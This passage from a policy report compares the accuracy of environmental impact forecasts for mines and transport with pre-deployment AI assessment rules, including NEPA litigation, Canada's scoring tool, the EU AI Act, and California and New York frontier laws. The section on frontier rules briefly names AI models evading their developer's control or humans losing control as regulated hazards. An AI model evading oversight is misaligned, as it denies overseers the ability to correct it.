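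Something similar might work for mines. In Kuipers and colleagues' sample, 13 mines were close to surface water and had rock with a moderate or high potential to release acid or other contaminants. Eleven of them broke a surface water standard, although ten of those 11 had been forecast to comply. Only four of the other 12 mines broke one. Looking only at the rock and the distance to water would have predicted the results more accurately than the detailed forecasts did, but the researchers noticed this pattern after they knew the results, so it still needs testing on other mines. Comparison with finished projects also accounts for the effect of the approval process, because those projects went through it too.

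But a promoter who expects officials to halve the forecast can double it first. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue for changing the incentives of people who don't want an accurate forecast. They propose independent reviews, open publication of forecasts, and national grants that a city can spend on any kind of transport, so that the city gets no extra money by exaggerating the case for a railway.

Random error, by contrast, can be reduced with more rock samples or better traffic counts. Forecasters should state whatever uncertainty remains as a range, as *Accountability and Transparency in British Columbia's Mining Sector* (Al Bouchi, Collard and Dempsey, 2025) recommends for mines. Engineers can then leave a margin, for example by building a treatment plant larger than the central forecast requires.

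### Changes to the project

Forecasts are based on plans, and companies often depart from their plans. The 1979 forecast for Zortman and Landusky assumed that the company would mine only oxide ore, but by 1993 it was also mining sulfide ore. Road forecasters also rely on land-use plans, and the actual development is often quite different.

The economy can change a project as much as its owner does. *Does regulation delay mines?* (2024), a follow-up to the coal-mine audit, covers 27 mines that British Columbia approved from 1995 onwards. Only seven opened on time, and 13 had never operated by April 2024. Eleven had shut down temporarily at some point, usually because the price of their product had fallen. Among the mines with enough data, production was 77 percent below the forecast, employment 82 percent below and corporate tax 100 percent below. (The policy brief by Al Bouchi and colleagues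 gives 88 percent for employment, without explaining the difference.)

These shortfalls partly reflect the scoring. The researchers counted every year of delay as zero and stopped counting at the forecast closing date. A mine that opened five years late and then ran five years longer than planned would score zero for the years of delay and get no credit for the extra years. So the figures don't separate exaggeration by the companies from bad luck with prices. Either way, officials approved the mines based on benefits that mostly did not arrive when forecast.

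A forecast redone after the plan changes can still come too late to prevent harm. The agencies wrote new reviews for the Zortman and Landusky mines, but acid was already running from the dumps by the time of the 1993 review.

### Missing feedback

The people who wrote a mine's impact statement may have retired before a nearby creek turns acid, whereas a weather forecaster finds out within a day whether it rained. Acid drainage can last for decades or centuries after a mine closes, but most of the mining statements that Singh and colleagues checked for their time horizon covered no more than four years after closure.

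Even when the results exist, someone has to collect them. Kuipers and colleagues found no earlier comparison of NEPA forecasts with actual water quality at a mine. They spent about 16 months requesting the environmental reviews and obtained them for 71 of the 137 major mines subject to NEPA. Al Bouchi and colleagues report that no provincial agency in British Columbia is responsible for comparing a mine's economic results with its forecasts.

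Without such comparisons, forecasters have little chance to improve. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no sign that rail or road forecasts had become more accurate over 30 years. They suspect that rail promoters had learned that high forecasts get projects built and that nobody suffers much when ridership falls short.

Forecasters can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Road traffic in Denmark fell after the oil crises of the 1970s, and Danish forecasters adjusted their models as if the decline would last. Traffic then boomed. Over about a decade, the average error in their forecasts grew from 3 percent to 55 percent.

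### What carries over to AI systems

None of these studies covers AI, so applying their findings to AI requires inference. The problem of forecasters having a stake in the outcome should carry over almost unchanged, because the organisation that assesses an AI system is often the one that built it or wants to use it, and it has the same reasons as a mining company to expect good results.

Assessors of AI systems will probably also take it on faith that safeguards work, such as filters on a system's output or an employee who reviews its decisions. Canada's assessment for government systems, for example, lowers a system's risk score for planned safeguards. The calculation for ten measures may come out worse for AI, because one weakness can defeat several safeguards at once. But developers can test a filter against thousands of attacks before release, whereas nobody can test a waste dump against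 a century of storms in advance.

Changes to the project are likely to be a bigger problem. Expanding a mine takes years and usually a new permit, but a company can update its software overnight, and customers can put it to uses that the assessor never considered.

Forecasters could get much better feedback on AI deployments than they do on mines, because software can record every decision and many harms will appear within weeks. But the records only cover what the system did, so someone still has to find out what happened to the people affected.

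The geology, the storms and the slow chemistry are specific to physical sites, but assessors of AI systems can repeat the mistake behind the composite rock sample at Zortman and Landusky. A system that is accurate on average may do badly for a small group of people, just as one dump can turn acidic at a mine whose rock is neutral on average. Faulty software can also cause harm over a wider area than a mine's pollution, because an organisation can install it in hundreds of offices.

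Bias may also be harder to correct in forecasts about AI. A city planning its first underground railway can look up how dozens of others turned out, but the developer of a new kind of AI system may have few finished projects to compare it with. Flyvbjerg and colleagues warn that choosing the right comparison is harder when the technology is unfamiliar.

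## How did environmental review come to be written for the courts?

NEPA, as passed, did not provide for lawsuits. It required agencies to prepare a "detailed statement" of environmental effects but specified no consequence for preparing a poor one, or none. Within two years, federal judges settled the matter by blocking decisions that agencies had made without a proper review. They could not block a project for inaccurate forecasts, because nobody yet knew whether the forecasts were accurate. So agencies came to worry more about omissions than errors.

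### Calvert Cliffs

When NEPA took effect in 1970, the Baltimore Gas and Electric Company was already building a nuclear power station at Calvert Cliffs, on the Maryland shore of Chesapeake Bay. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear plants, adopted NEPA rules that required little of it. The Commission's staff would write an environmental statement and submit it with the licence application, but the hearing board would not consider environmental questions unless somebody raised them. If another agency had certified that a plant met water quality standards, the Commission would not independently weigh the damage to the water.

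Local opponents sued, and in July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the rules. Judge J. Skelly Wright asked what purpose a statement could serve if officials only had to pass it along unopened with the other folders. The court held that NEPA's procedures were duties that judges could enforce. Judges would probably not overturn a decision just because they disagreed with how the agency had balanced the environment against other goals, but they would do so if the agency had not considered the environment fully and in good faith.

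Sankar (2026) explains in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* that opponents of a project sue under the Administrative Procedure Act rather than NEPA itself. That act lets people challenge unlawful action by an agency. Sankar works for the environmental law group Earthjustice and used to defend the government in NEPA cases. Until December 2026, opponents of most projects had up to six years to file suit.

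A developer could lose its permit if such a case succeeded. The Congressional Research Service describes vacatur, which cancels the agency's approval, as the "ordinary" remedy under the Administrative Procedure Act. Courts typically used it when an agency had skipped the review or broken a procedural rule in a way that cast "serious doubt" on the decision. Injunctions, which order work to stop, were less common. Before issuing one, a judge had to weigh the seriousness of the harm, the order's effect on each side, and the public interest.

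### What a judge can check

Opponents often sue before the project has had time to do any harm, so the judge can review the impact statement and the agency's files but not the project's effects. At Grouse Creek, the Idaho gold mine whose liner leaked, cyanide readings disproved the Forest Service's reassuring forecast three years after it was made. In 1992 a judge could have confirmed that the Forest Service had considered leaks, but not that its forecast was wrong.

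In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court considered a company's plan to build a ski resort on national forest land in Washington State, near the winter range of a large herd of mule deer. The state's game department thought the herd could shrink by more than half, while the Forest Service's impact statement put the loss at no more than 15 percent. The Court held that the statement had to discuss mitigation in reasonable detail, but that NEPA required neither a finished mitigation plan nor any actual mitigation. It therefore did not need to decide which forecast was right.

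This may be one reason agencies so readily assume in their statements that safeguards will work. An agency could largely satisfy the law by describing a mine's liner and drains, without showing how often such liners had leaked at other mines. Some lower courts have since asked agencies to discuss whether their measures would work, but a discussion is still much easier to produce than a record of past results.

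Suppose someone comments that a planned bypass might disturb bats. Surveying the bats takes a summer and adds 40 pages to the impact statement. If the highway agency skips the survey, an opponent can show the judge that the agency ignored a comment. If it does the survey but badly miscounts the bats, the opponent needs an expert to attack the method, and judges usually defer to the agency's experts. The agency's lawyers will therefore recommend the survey even if nobody expects it to affect the route.

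The same lawyers have little reason to object to a needless warning, because a false alarm rarely gives anyone grounds to sue. They may also prefer "impacts on bats may occur" to a number that a hostile expert could attack. Both habits fit the audits, which found few missed topics and many vague predictions. The courts can't be the whole explanation, because British and Australian forecasts had similar weaknesses even though lawsuits played a much smaller part in those countries.

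In *Toward a smarter NEPA*, Karkkainen similarly complained that American agencies overload their statements to protect them in court. In the 2025 case about the Utah railway, Justice Kavanaugh also blamed the courts for pushing "litigation-averse agencies" into ever longer statements. Neither account measures how many pages agencies add for fear of lawsuits. Statements also grew because agencies used them to document compliance with other laws, and because scientists had more to report.

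### How long statements are and how long they take

The limit of 150 pages for an ordinary impact statement began in 1978 as advice from the Council on Environmental Quality, and no judge would cancel an approval because the statement was too long. The Council later counted the pages of final statements from 2013 to 2018, not including appendices. The average was 661 pages and the median was 447, about three times the length recommended for an ordinary project. A quarter of the statements had at least 748 pages.

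Congress made the page limits binding in 2023, but they still exclude appendices. An agency that fears a lawsuit can move material such as a bat survey to an appendix, where a judge can still find it, so a shorter statement does not prove that the agency did less work.

The Council's main study of duration covered 1,276 statements that agencies completed between 2010 and 2018. The statements took an average of 4.5 years from the notice of intent to the final decision, with a median of 3.5 years. A quarter took more than six years, and some very long reviews raised the average above the median.

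The Council's newest figures are lower, with a median of 2.2 years for statements completed in 2024. That is 28 percent less than in 2020, which implies a 2020 median of about three years. Joule Post reports that the White House puts the average review for an energy project at 4.5 years, which is also the Council's average for all statements from 2010 to 2018. Comparing 4.5 with 2.2 would exaggerate the improvement because it compares an average with a median.

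The two-year deadline that Congress added in 2023 may explain some of the recent drop, though more than half of the 2024 statements still took longer than two years. Some of those reviews began before the deadline existed. Agencies can also shorten the official duration by doing more of the work before they publish the notice that marks its start. The 2024 figure covers only completed reviews, so it leaves out difficult ones that are still under way.

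### How often people sue

The best-known estimates of how often NEPA decisions end up in court differ by a factor of more than 100. In *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (2020), John Ruple and Kayla Race reviewed 1,499 federal court cases and estimated one suit for every 450 NEPA decisions, or about 0.2 percent. In *NEPA Litigation over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2023), Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson examined 355 projects with completed impact statements and found suits against 28 percent.

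Both estimates can be right, because Ruple and Race divided the number of lawsuits by all NEPA decisions, the great majority of which are categorical exclusions such as repaving a road. Suppose agencies make 45,000 decisions in a year and opponents file 100 suits, or one per 450 decisions. About 1 percent of the decisions, or 450, involve a full impact statement. If half of the suits concern those statements, one statement in nine ends up in court. Bennon and Wilson looked only at impact statements for large energy and transport projects, which tend to attract more opposition than a forest campground plan.

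They also counted different lawsuits. Bennon and Wilson included any suit against a project before its development. Of the projects with suits, 89 percent faced a NEPA claim, or about 25 percent of all 355 projects.

| Estimate | What it counts | Out of | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruple and Race | NEPA suits | All NEPA decisions, including exclusions | 0.2% |
| Bennon and Wilson | Projects that faced any suit | Large energy and transport projects with an impact statement | 28% |
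| Bennon and Wilson, NEPA claims only | Projects that faced a NEPA claim | The same projects | About 25% |

The 28 percent figure is more useful to a company planning a transmission line, while the lower figure is better for judging whether NEPA as a whole produces many lawsuits. Even among similar projects, the rate depends on which ones a study includes. Bennon and Wilson found suits against nearly two-thirds of solar projects. According to Joule Post, a July 2025 study by the research institute Resources for the Future found court challenges to nearly a third of solar projects with full impact statements, and to half of the wind projects.

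In *Dispelling the Myths of Permitting Reform and Identifying Effective Pathways Forward*, Adelman, Engels and colleagues (2025) reject the belief that opponents routinely use environmental laws to obstruct infrastructure. They also dispute that federal reviews cause most delays and failures. The low rate of lawsuits supports their first point, at least for NEPA decisions in general.

Even at a low rate, lawsuits can have considerable influence on how agencies write. *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop*, from IFP, a think tank that wants faster permitting, points out that developers can't predict whether someone will sue, how long a case will last, or whether work will have to stop in the meantime. Agencies face the same uncertainty. If one statement in nine goes to court and nobody knows which, the cautious course is to prepare all nine for a judge's review.

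### Who wins, and how long cases last

The Breakthrough Institute, another think tank that favours faster permitting, studied 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80 percent of them. Joule Post puts the share at 71 percent for energy projects.

People who want fewer lawsuits take the agencies' 80 percent win rate as a sign that most suits have little merit. But agencies might also win often because they have spent years making their statements hard to attack. In that case, the win rate partly reflects that defensive work and would probably fall if they stopped doing it. We can't tell from the figure alone which explanation is right.

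The Institute's study also leaves out many disputes. Some agencies lose in a district court and don't appeal, while others settle or withdraw an approval once someone sues. The losing side decides whether an appeal is worth the money, so the cases that reach an appeals court are not a random sample. Contributors to Legal Planet, a blog by environmental law scholars at the University of California, have criticised the study.

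The Institute expanded its collection to more than 1,400 cases in 2025, and a study at Southern Methodist University covers more than 2,000. More cases give a better estimate of who wins and make it easier to compare courts or types of project. But even a large collection of lawsuits leaves out the decisions that nobody challenged, so it can't show how often people sue.

The estimates of delay conflict for a similar reason. *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time* (2026) cites the Institute's finding that litigation adds an average of 4.2 years to the projects it affects, and Joule Post gives 3.9 years for energy projects. The Institute measured the time from the publication of the environmental review to the end of the appeal, but a project loses all of that time only if no work could have gone ahead during it. Unless a judge orders a halt, a company can often keep building while the case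 continues, though its lenders may refuse to pay for work that a court could still stop.

Resources for the Future compared projects that opponents had challenged in court with projects they had not. Joule Post reports that the challenged projects took 53 months to begin operating and the others took 38. The 15-month difference is about a third of the Institute's 3.9 years, and it too may overstate the delay that lawsuits cause. Opponents presumably choose projects on sensitive sites or with many unhappy neighbours, and those would probably have taken longer even without a lawsuit.

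Both estimates also leave out any time that agencies spend preparing for lawsuits that nobody files. If an agency spends a year on extra studies only because it fears a lawsuit, that year still counts as review time rather than litigation.

### Changes made before anyone reads the document

The main defence of NEPA is that it changes projects while officials are still planning them. In *The Effect of NEPA Outside the Courtroom* (2009), Michael Gerrard, the lawyer who reads the accuracy audits favourably, looks for the Act's benefits outside litigation.

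Environmental review can work by deterring projects or by prompting their redesign. An official who knows that an impact statement will have to describe the flooding of a valley may never propose the reservoir. Engineers who have to map the wetlands along a route often find that moving the road 200 metres would avoid most of them, and they move it before the public sees a draft. The final statement then reports little damage, so a reader might conclude that the review accomplished nothing.

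The mitigated finding of no significant impact can save agencies and developers years of review, which gives them a strong reason to redesign projects. The environment benefits if the promised changes happen and work, but the evidence from mines suggests one shouldn't assume either.

A review can also help by slowing officials down. In the early 1990s the Department of Energy was under pressure to choose a technology for making tritium, a material used in nuclear weapons. Energy Secretary James Watkins told Congress in 1992 "thank God for NEPA", because without the review the department might have had to accept the wrong choice for the country.

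Systematic evidence of deterrence is harder to find, since there are hardly any records of projects, such as reservoirs, that officials decided not to propose. Redesigns are easier to study. In 1999, Adam Barker and Christopher Wood evaluated environmental assessment in eight European Union countries and found that it led developers to change their projects, though seldom fundamentally. Developers might have made some of those changes anyway, to satisfy planners or neighbours.

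The European result is also some evidence that assessment can improve projects without American levels of litigation. Enforcement may still be necessary, because European planning authorities can refuse permission if they dislike what they read, while an American agency is often reviewing a project it wants to build or approve. Without the threat of a lawsuit, such an agency might return to the Atomic Energy Commission's practice of passing environmental reports along unopened.

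This defence doesn't require long documents, however. If most of the benefit comes from mapping the wetlands early, the agency could describe the results in 100 pages instead of 600. Many of the extra pages are there to help the decision hold up in court.

### Seven County

The Supreme Court tried to reduce the pressure on agencies in May 2025, when it decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A group of counties wanted an 88-mile line to carry crude oil from Utah's Uinta Basin to the national rail network. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railways, wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court cancelled the approval anyway, partly because the Board had not fully analysed the extra drilling at one end of the line and the refining at the other.

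No justice voted to uphold that ruling. The Court held that the Board did not have to analyse those separate projects, and it told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on which effects to study and in how much depth. It also made approvals harder to cancel by saying that a gap in a statement need not undo an approval unless there is reason to believe the agency might have rejected the project after filling the gap.

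Before this ruling, an agency's safest response to a comment about a remote effect was to study the effect. Now the agency can usually explain in a paragraph why the effect lies outside its review. Federal agencies began publishing narrower NEPA procedures on June 30, 2025, about a month after the decision, in response to the ruling and a presidential order. The new procedures would require reviews for fewer projects and give officials less time to look for harm, according to Axios' *Environmental permitting review narrowed in wake of Supreme Court decision* (2025).

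The ruling gives agencies less reason to pad their impact statements, but it also protects them when they leave out effects people will care about, such as air pollution from the extra drilling.

### The 2026 Act

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of December 2026 goes further than the Court. Joule Post reports that the Senate passed it 62 to 33 and the House passed the Senate's text unchanged, 249 to 176. *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) reports that an unusual alliance of business groups, unions, and the fossil fuel and renewable energy industries supported it. Many large environmental groups opposed it, and most Democrats in Congress voted against it.

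The Act sends fewer projects through review by expanding the list of those that don't count as major federal actions. According to a summary of the final changes by Democrats on the Senate energy and environment committees, projects that the Department of Transportation funds can fall outside NEPA only if the federal share of the cost is below $10 million. The list also includes federally funded broadband along a route that an agency has already analysed. When a project still needs review, the agency can reuse analysis from a similar project.

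The Congressional Research Service's summary of the bill as introduced in the Senate in September describes other changes to the review. A developer could ask for a full impact statement where the agency would have written only an environmental assessment. The other agencies involved would have to accept the lead agency's choice of the level of review.

The new Act also puts more pressure on agencies to meet their deadlines. According to a memo by Bookbinder (2026), an opponent of the bill, the September version would let developers go to court to enforce the deadline for each step of a review. If an agency missed one, the senior career officials responsible would have to spend at least half their working week fixing the problem, and the agency's head could not travel more than 25 miles from the office on official business until the review and all remaining permits were done. The travel restriction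 was still in the bill when senators revised it in November.

The largest changes concern what happens after approval.

| | Before the Act | Under the Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to sue | Up to six years for most projects | 150 days |
| Who can sue | People harmed by the decision, over an issue that anyone had raised in comments | People who raised the issue themselves in comments and who allege direct harm |
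| First court | Usually a district court | An appeals court |
| Remedy for a flawed review | The court could cancel the approval, send the review back or, less often, stop the work | The court can only send the review back, and the approval stays in force |
| Stopping work before a ruling | Possible under a demanding test | Not possible for a NEPA violation alone |

Joule Post reports that the 150-day limit applies to every suit filed on or after December 3, 2026. The rule about comments applies only to projects whose comment period falls after that date. Most cases go to the appeals court for the project's region. According to the committee Democrats' summary, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., hears cases about projects under the Natural Gas Act or the Federal Power Act, agency regulations, and projects with no physical location.

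The shorter deadline may matter least. Highway projects already had a 150-day limit, and even Bookbinder concedes that people who took part in a review have enough time to decide whether to sue. They can start a case in an appeals court with a one-page petition and make their detailed arguments months later. But neighbours who first hear about a project when construction starts will probably have missed both the deadline and the comment period.

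The Act should also save time by sending cases straight to an appeals court. *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time* estimates that a typical NEPA case takes a year or more in district court, the stage the Act removes, and two or more years on appeal. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* cautioned that skipping the district court would not guarantee faster results.

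Bookbinder is more worried about the comment rule. A group can now sue only over problems it raised in its own comments. Previously, it could also sue over problems that another group had raised, since the agency had had a chance to respond. Lawyers for opponents will presumably advise each client to raise every issue that might matter later. The comments could then become as defensive as the impact statements, and agencies would have to answer all of them.

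The bill's most important change is its limit on remedies. Under the text that Sankar quotes, a court that finds a NEPA violation could only "remand, without vacatur or issuance of an injunction". The agency would have to correct its review, but the company could keep building in the meantime. Bookbinder expects agencies to put as little effort as possible into reviews, because a lawsuit would no longer endanger the project.

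Some supporters of the bill argued that courts could still order a halt under the Administrative Procedure Act. Sankar disagrees, because every suit to enforce NEPA already relies on that law, and the new limits apply to those suits. Sankar's reading seems more natural, since the limits would restrict almost nothing if opponents could avoid them by citing the law they have always used.

It is less certain whether a corrected review can still change anything. Another part of the Act restricts an agency's power to revoke or modify a permit after issuing it. Sankar and Bookbinder conclude that an agency could not act on serious harm it discovered in its second review. The law firm Arnold & Porter reads the restriction more narrowly in a memo published by C2ES Action (2026), a climate advocacy group that supported the bill. The firm points to exceptions for court orders and for actions "taken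 pursuant to any applicable law or regulation". It also argues that opponents keep most of their remedies under other environmental laws, and that agencies will still need NEPA analysis to defend their permits in those cases.

Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Earthjustice brings such suits and C2ES Action paid for the memo. No court has ruled on the question. The memo's argument is strongest for projects that also need another permit, such as one under the Clean Water Act, because the company could still lose that permit over a weak analysis of the river. The argument is weaker for harms that only NEPA requires anyone to consider.

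The change may matter less than either side expects, because courts had already become reluctant to cancel approvals. Bookbinder notes that judges knew an agency would probably reach the same decision after correcting its impact statement, and the Seven County ruling gave them another reason to leave permits in place.

If agencies no longer need to write for judges, they could produce shorter statements with clearer forecasts, or they could save money by doing fewer studies and producing shorter statements with forecasts as vague as before. Under the new rules, a court can still send back a review that ignores the bats, but an agency faces no more consequences than before for predicting the wrong number of them.

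## What do AI laws require to be assessed before deployment?

In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed that public agencies complete an algorithmic impact assessment before using software to make or support decisions about people. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) based the proposal partly on the environmental impact statements required by the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). They conceded that these statements had not ended environmental damage, but credited them with making federal agencies more alert to it and with informing the public.

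Under the proposal, an agency would list its automated decision systems, describe the purpose of each, and assess the risk of errors, bias and other harm. It would also plan how outside researchers could study each system once it was running. The agency would do all this before committing to a system, and the public could comment. Anyone who thought the assessment inadequate could complain to an oversight body or go to court. The agency would have to renew the assessment regularly, for example every two years.

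The proposal went further than NEPA, which does not forbid harmful projects, because a successful challenge could stop an agency from using a system that "fails to benefit affected communities". The assessment would also cover systems an agency had not bought. Palantir, a data analysis company, had given its software to the New Orleans police for free, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council. After reporters revealed it, the mayor's office let the contract expire.

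Lawmakers have since adopted the proposal's self-assessment more readily than its other parts. For example, none of the main rules gives the public a chance to comment on a draft.

### Rules for systems that make decisions about people

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, comes closest to AI Now's proposal. It binds federal departments even when a system only helps an official decide. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples of such decisions, including assessing applications for benefits, admitting people to Canada and approving medicines. A department must fill in a questionnaire when design begins and again before the system goes into use, then publish the final results. It must update them on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes.

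The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a written description instead of a score. This requirement applies to deployers, the organisations that use a system, not the developers that build it. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists the deployers covered as public bodies, companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe how they will use it, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to those people, and what they will do if the harm occurs. They must send this description to a national regulator, and public bodies must also enter a summary in an EU database, most of which is public.

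A deployer could comply with Article 27 without making any auditable predictions, because the article does not require it to estimate how likely a harm is, how bad it would be or when it would occur. The deployer can reuse an assessment from a similar case, and it decides for itself when the assessment is out of date. The article does not oblige it to hold back a system if the assessment is unfavorable.

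Article 27 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The same regulation lets a deployer copy relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law already requires for high-risk uses of personal data, into its Article 27 assessment. Systems on the market before the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit-scoring system for years without assessing it under Article 27.

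Since January 2026, regulations from California's privacy agency have required a business to assess certain risky uses of personal data before starting them. These uses include selling the data and using automated technology to decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The official goal is to restrict or prohibit uses whose risks to people's privacy outweigh their benefits, but the business itself weighs the two and records whether it will go ahead. It must review the assessment every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess uses that began before 2026.

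Colorado has dropped its assessment requirement. A 2024 Act would have required businesses to assess high-risk systems every year and to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms. After two years of criticism and delay, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, before the Act had taken effect, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) lists annual impact assessments among the duties the legislature removed. The replacement passed 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new duties begin on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*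 (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI could delay them.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), relies on disclosure. A developer must tell deployers about a system's known risks, limitations and harmful uses, but may have nothing to disclose about a risk it has never looked for. If a system contributes to a decision to refuse someone a job, loan or benefit, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role. The person can then ask for a human to reconsider the decision, where that is "commercially reasonable". Reisman and colleagues had worried that a careless definition would make agencies assess spell-checkers. Colorado's list of exempt technologies includes spell-checking, calculators and firewalls.

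The table includes Colorado's 2024 Act to show what the state gave up.

| | Canada's Directive | EU AI Act, Article 27 | California privacy rules | Colorado's 2024 Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who assesses | Federal departments | Public bodies, public-service companies, some lenders and insurers | Businesses with risky uses of personal data | Businesses using high-risk systems |
| Which harms | Harm to rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems | Harm to fundamental rights | Mainly harm to privacy | Discrimination |
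| Published? | Yes | Usually a summary, for public bodies only | No | No |
| Who reviews it | Peer reviewers, for higher-impact systems | A regulator receives it | The privacy agency gets a summary and can request the rest | The attorney general, on request |
| What triggers an update | A set schedule, or a change in function or scope | The deployer considers it out of date | Three years, or a material change | One year, or a substantial modification |
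| Can a bad result stop deployment? | Not by itself, but it adds conditions | No | The business decides | No direct ban |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts December 2, 2027 | In force, with time for existing uses | Repealed before it took effect |

### How Canada turns answers into a score

Canada is the only one of the four that reduces the assessment to a number. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026) describes the current method, which uses 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Each answer is worth points, and questions about larger risks are worth more.

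Suppose the welfare office with the fraud-scoring system belonged to the Canadian government. Its answers to the risk questions might produce these invented scores:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | The office's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 10 | 22 | 14 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 29 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 28 |
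| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **90** |

The office then answers the mitigation questions, which are worth up to 77 points. They cover whom it consulted and what safeguards it has, such as checks on data quality, a record of each decision and a way to appeal. If the office earns at least 80 percent of those points, it can deduct 15 percent from its raw score; otherwise it deducts nothing.

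The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Scores up to 25 percent are Level I, 26 to 50 percent Level II, 51 to 75 percent Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

Eighty percent of 77 is 61.6, so the office needs 62 mitigation points.

- With 61 points, its score stays at 90. That is 90 ÷ 169, or 53 percent, which puts the system in Level III, "high impact".
- With 62 points, its score falls to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5. That is 45 percent, which puts the system in Level II, "moderate impact".

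A single point can therefore determine whether a human has to make the final decision on each claim (Level III) or the system can make it alone (Level II).

The deduction can lower a system by one level at most, and only if its raw score is not too far above a boundary. Raw scores from 87 to 99 can drop from Level III to Level II, and those from 129 to 149 from Level IV to Level III. A system that scores 152 or more stays in Level IV whatever its safeguards. Canada therefore gives much less credit for mitigation than many environmental consultants do. But the office still earns points for having safeguards, whether or not they work. If it completes the questionnaire at the design stage, as the Secretariat advises, many of those safeguards will only be plans. It can correct its answers in the second round, before the system goes into use.

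The rule for unknown answers seems harder to defend. The Secretariat tells departments that don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. If the welfare office didn't know the answers to risk questions that would have added six points, its raw score would be 84 instead of 90. The system would then be just under 50 percent and fall to Level II without any deduction for safeguards.

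For many systems, the deduction for safeguards does not change the impact level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps manage the employment insurance workload shows a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The system received no deduction for its safeguards but was still in Level I, where the Directive required neither peer review nor notice to the people affected.

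An auditor could not tell from a system's impact level, or from a score such as 53 percent, which harms the department expected or how many people they would affect. The questionnaire also asks how the system is expected to perform against targets, and an auditor might be able to check those answers if the department gave figures. The Secretariat requires regular updates partly because it considers the risks "difficult to fully anticipate" while a system is still in development.

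### Rules for frontier models and large platforms

A welfare office knows which decisions its AI system will affect, but the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) cannot list everything customers will do with it. Lawmakers have mostly responded by selecting a few severe hazards for assessment.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Its safety chapter lists four hazards: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. A developer that signs must decide in advance how much of each risk it will accept, then test the model, normally with help from outside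 evaluators. It generally must report to the Commission's AI Office before release, and it must not proceed while the risk is above the level it set.

Meta refused to sign the Code. The European Union noted in its July 2026 regulation that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that signatories have complied, although companies can rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking the underlying rules.

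California's SB 53 leaves more of the assessment to the company. It took effect on January 1, 2026, as the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessment by the day it releases a new model. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

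SB 53 doesn't set a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. But if the company's own framework sets one, releasing a model that reaches it would break the law. Precise promises therefore carry more legal risk than vague ones, as precise forecasts do for agencies under NEPA. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

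New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties from January 1, 2027. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026) reports that the largest developers will have to implement, publish and follow their own frameworks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and a heavily amended one in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final Act appears to have dropped that ban. New York could still become the more demanding state, since a new office in its financial regulator can write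 further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

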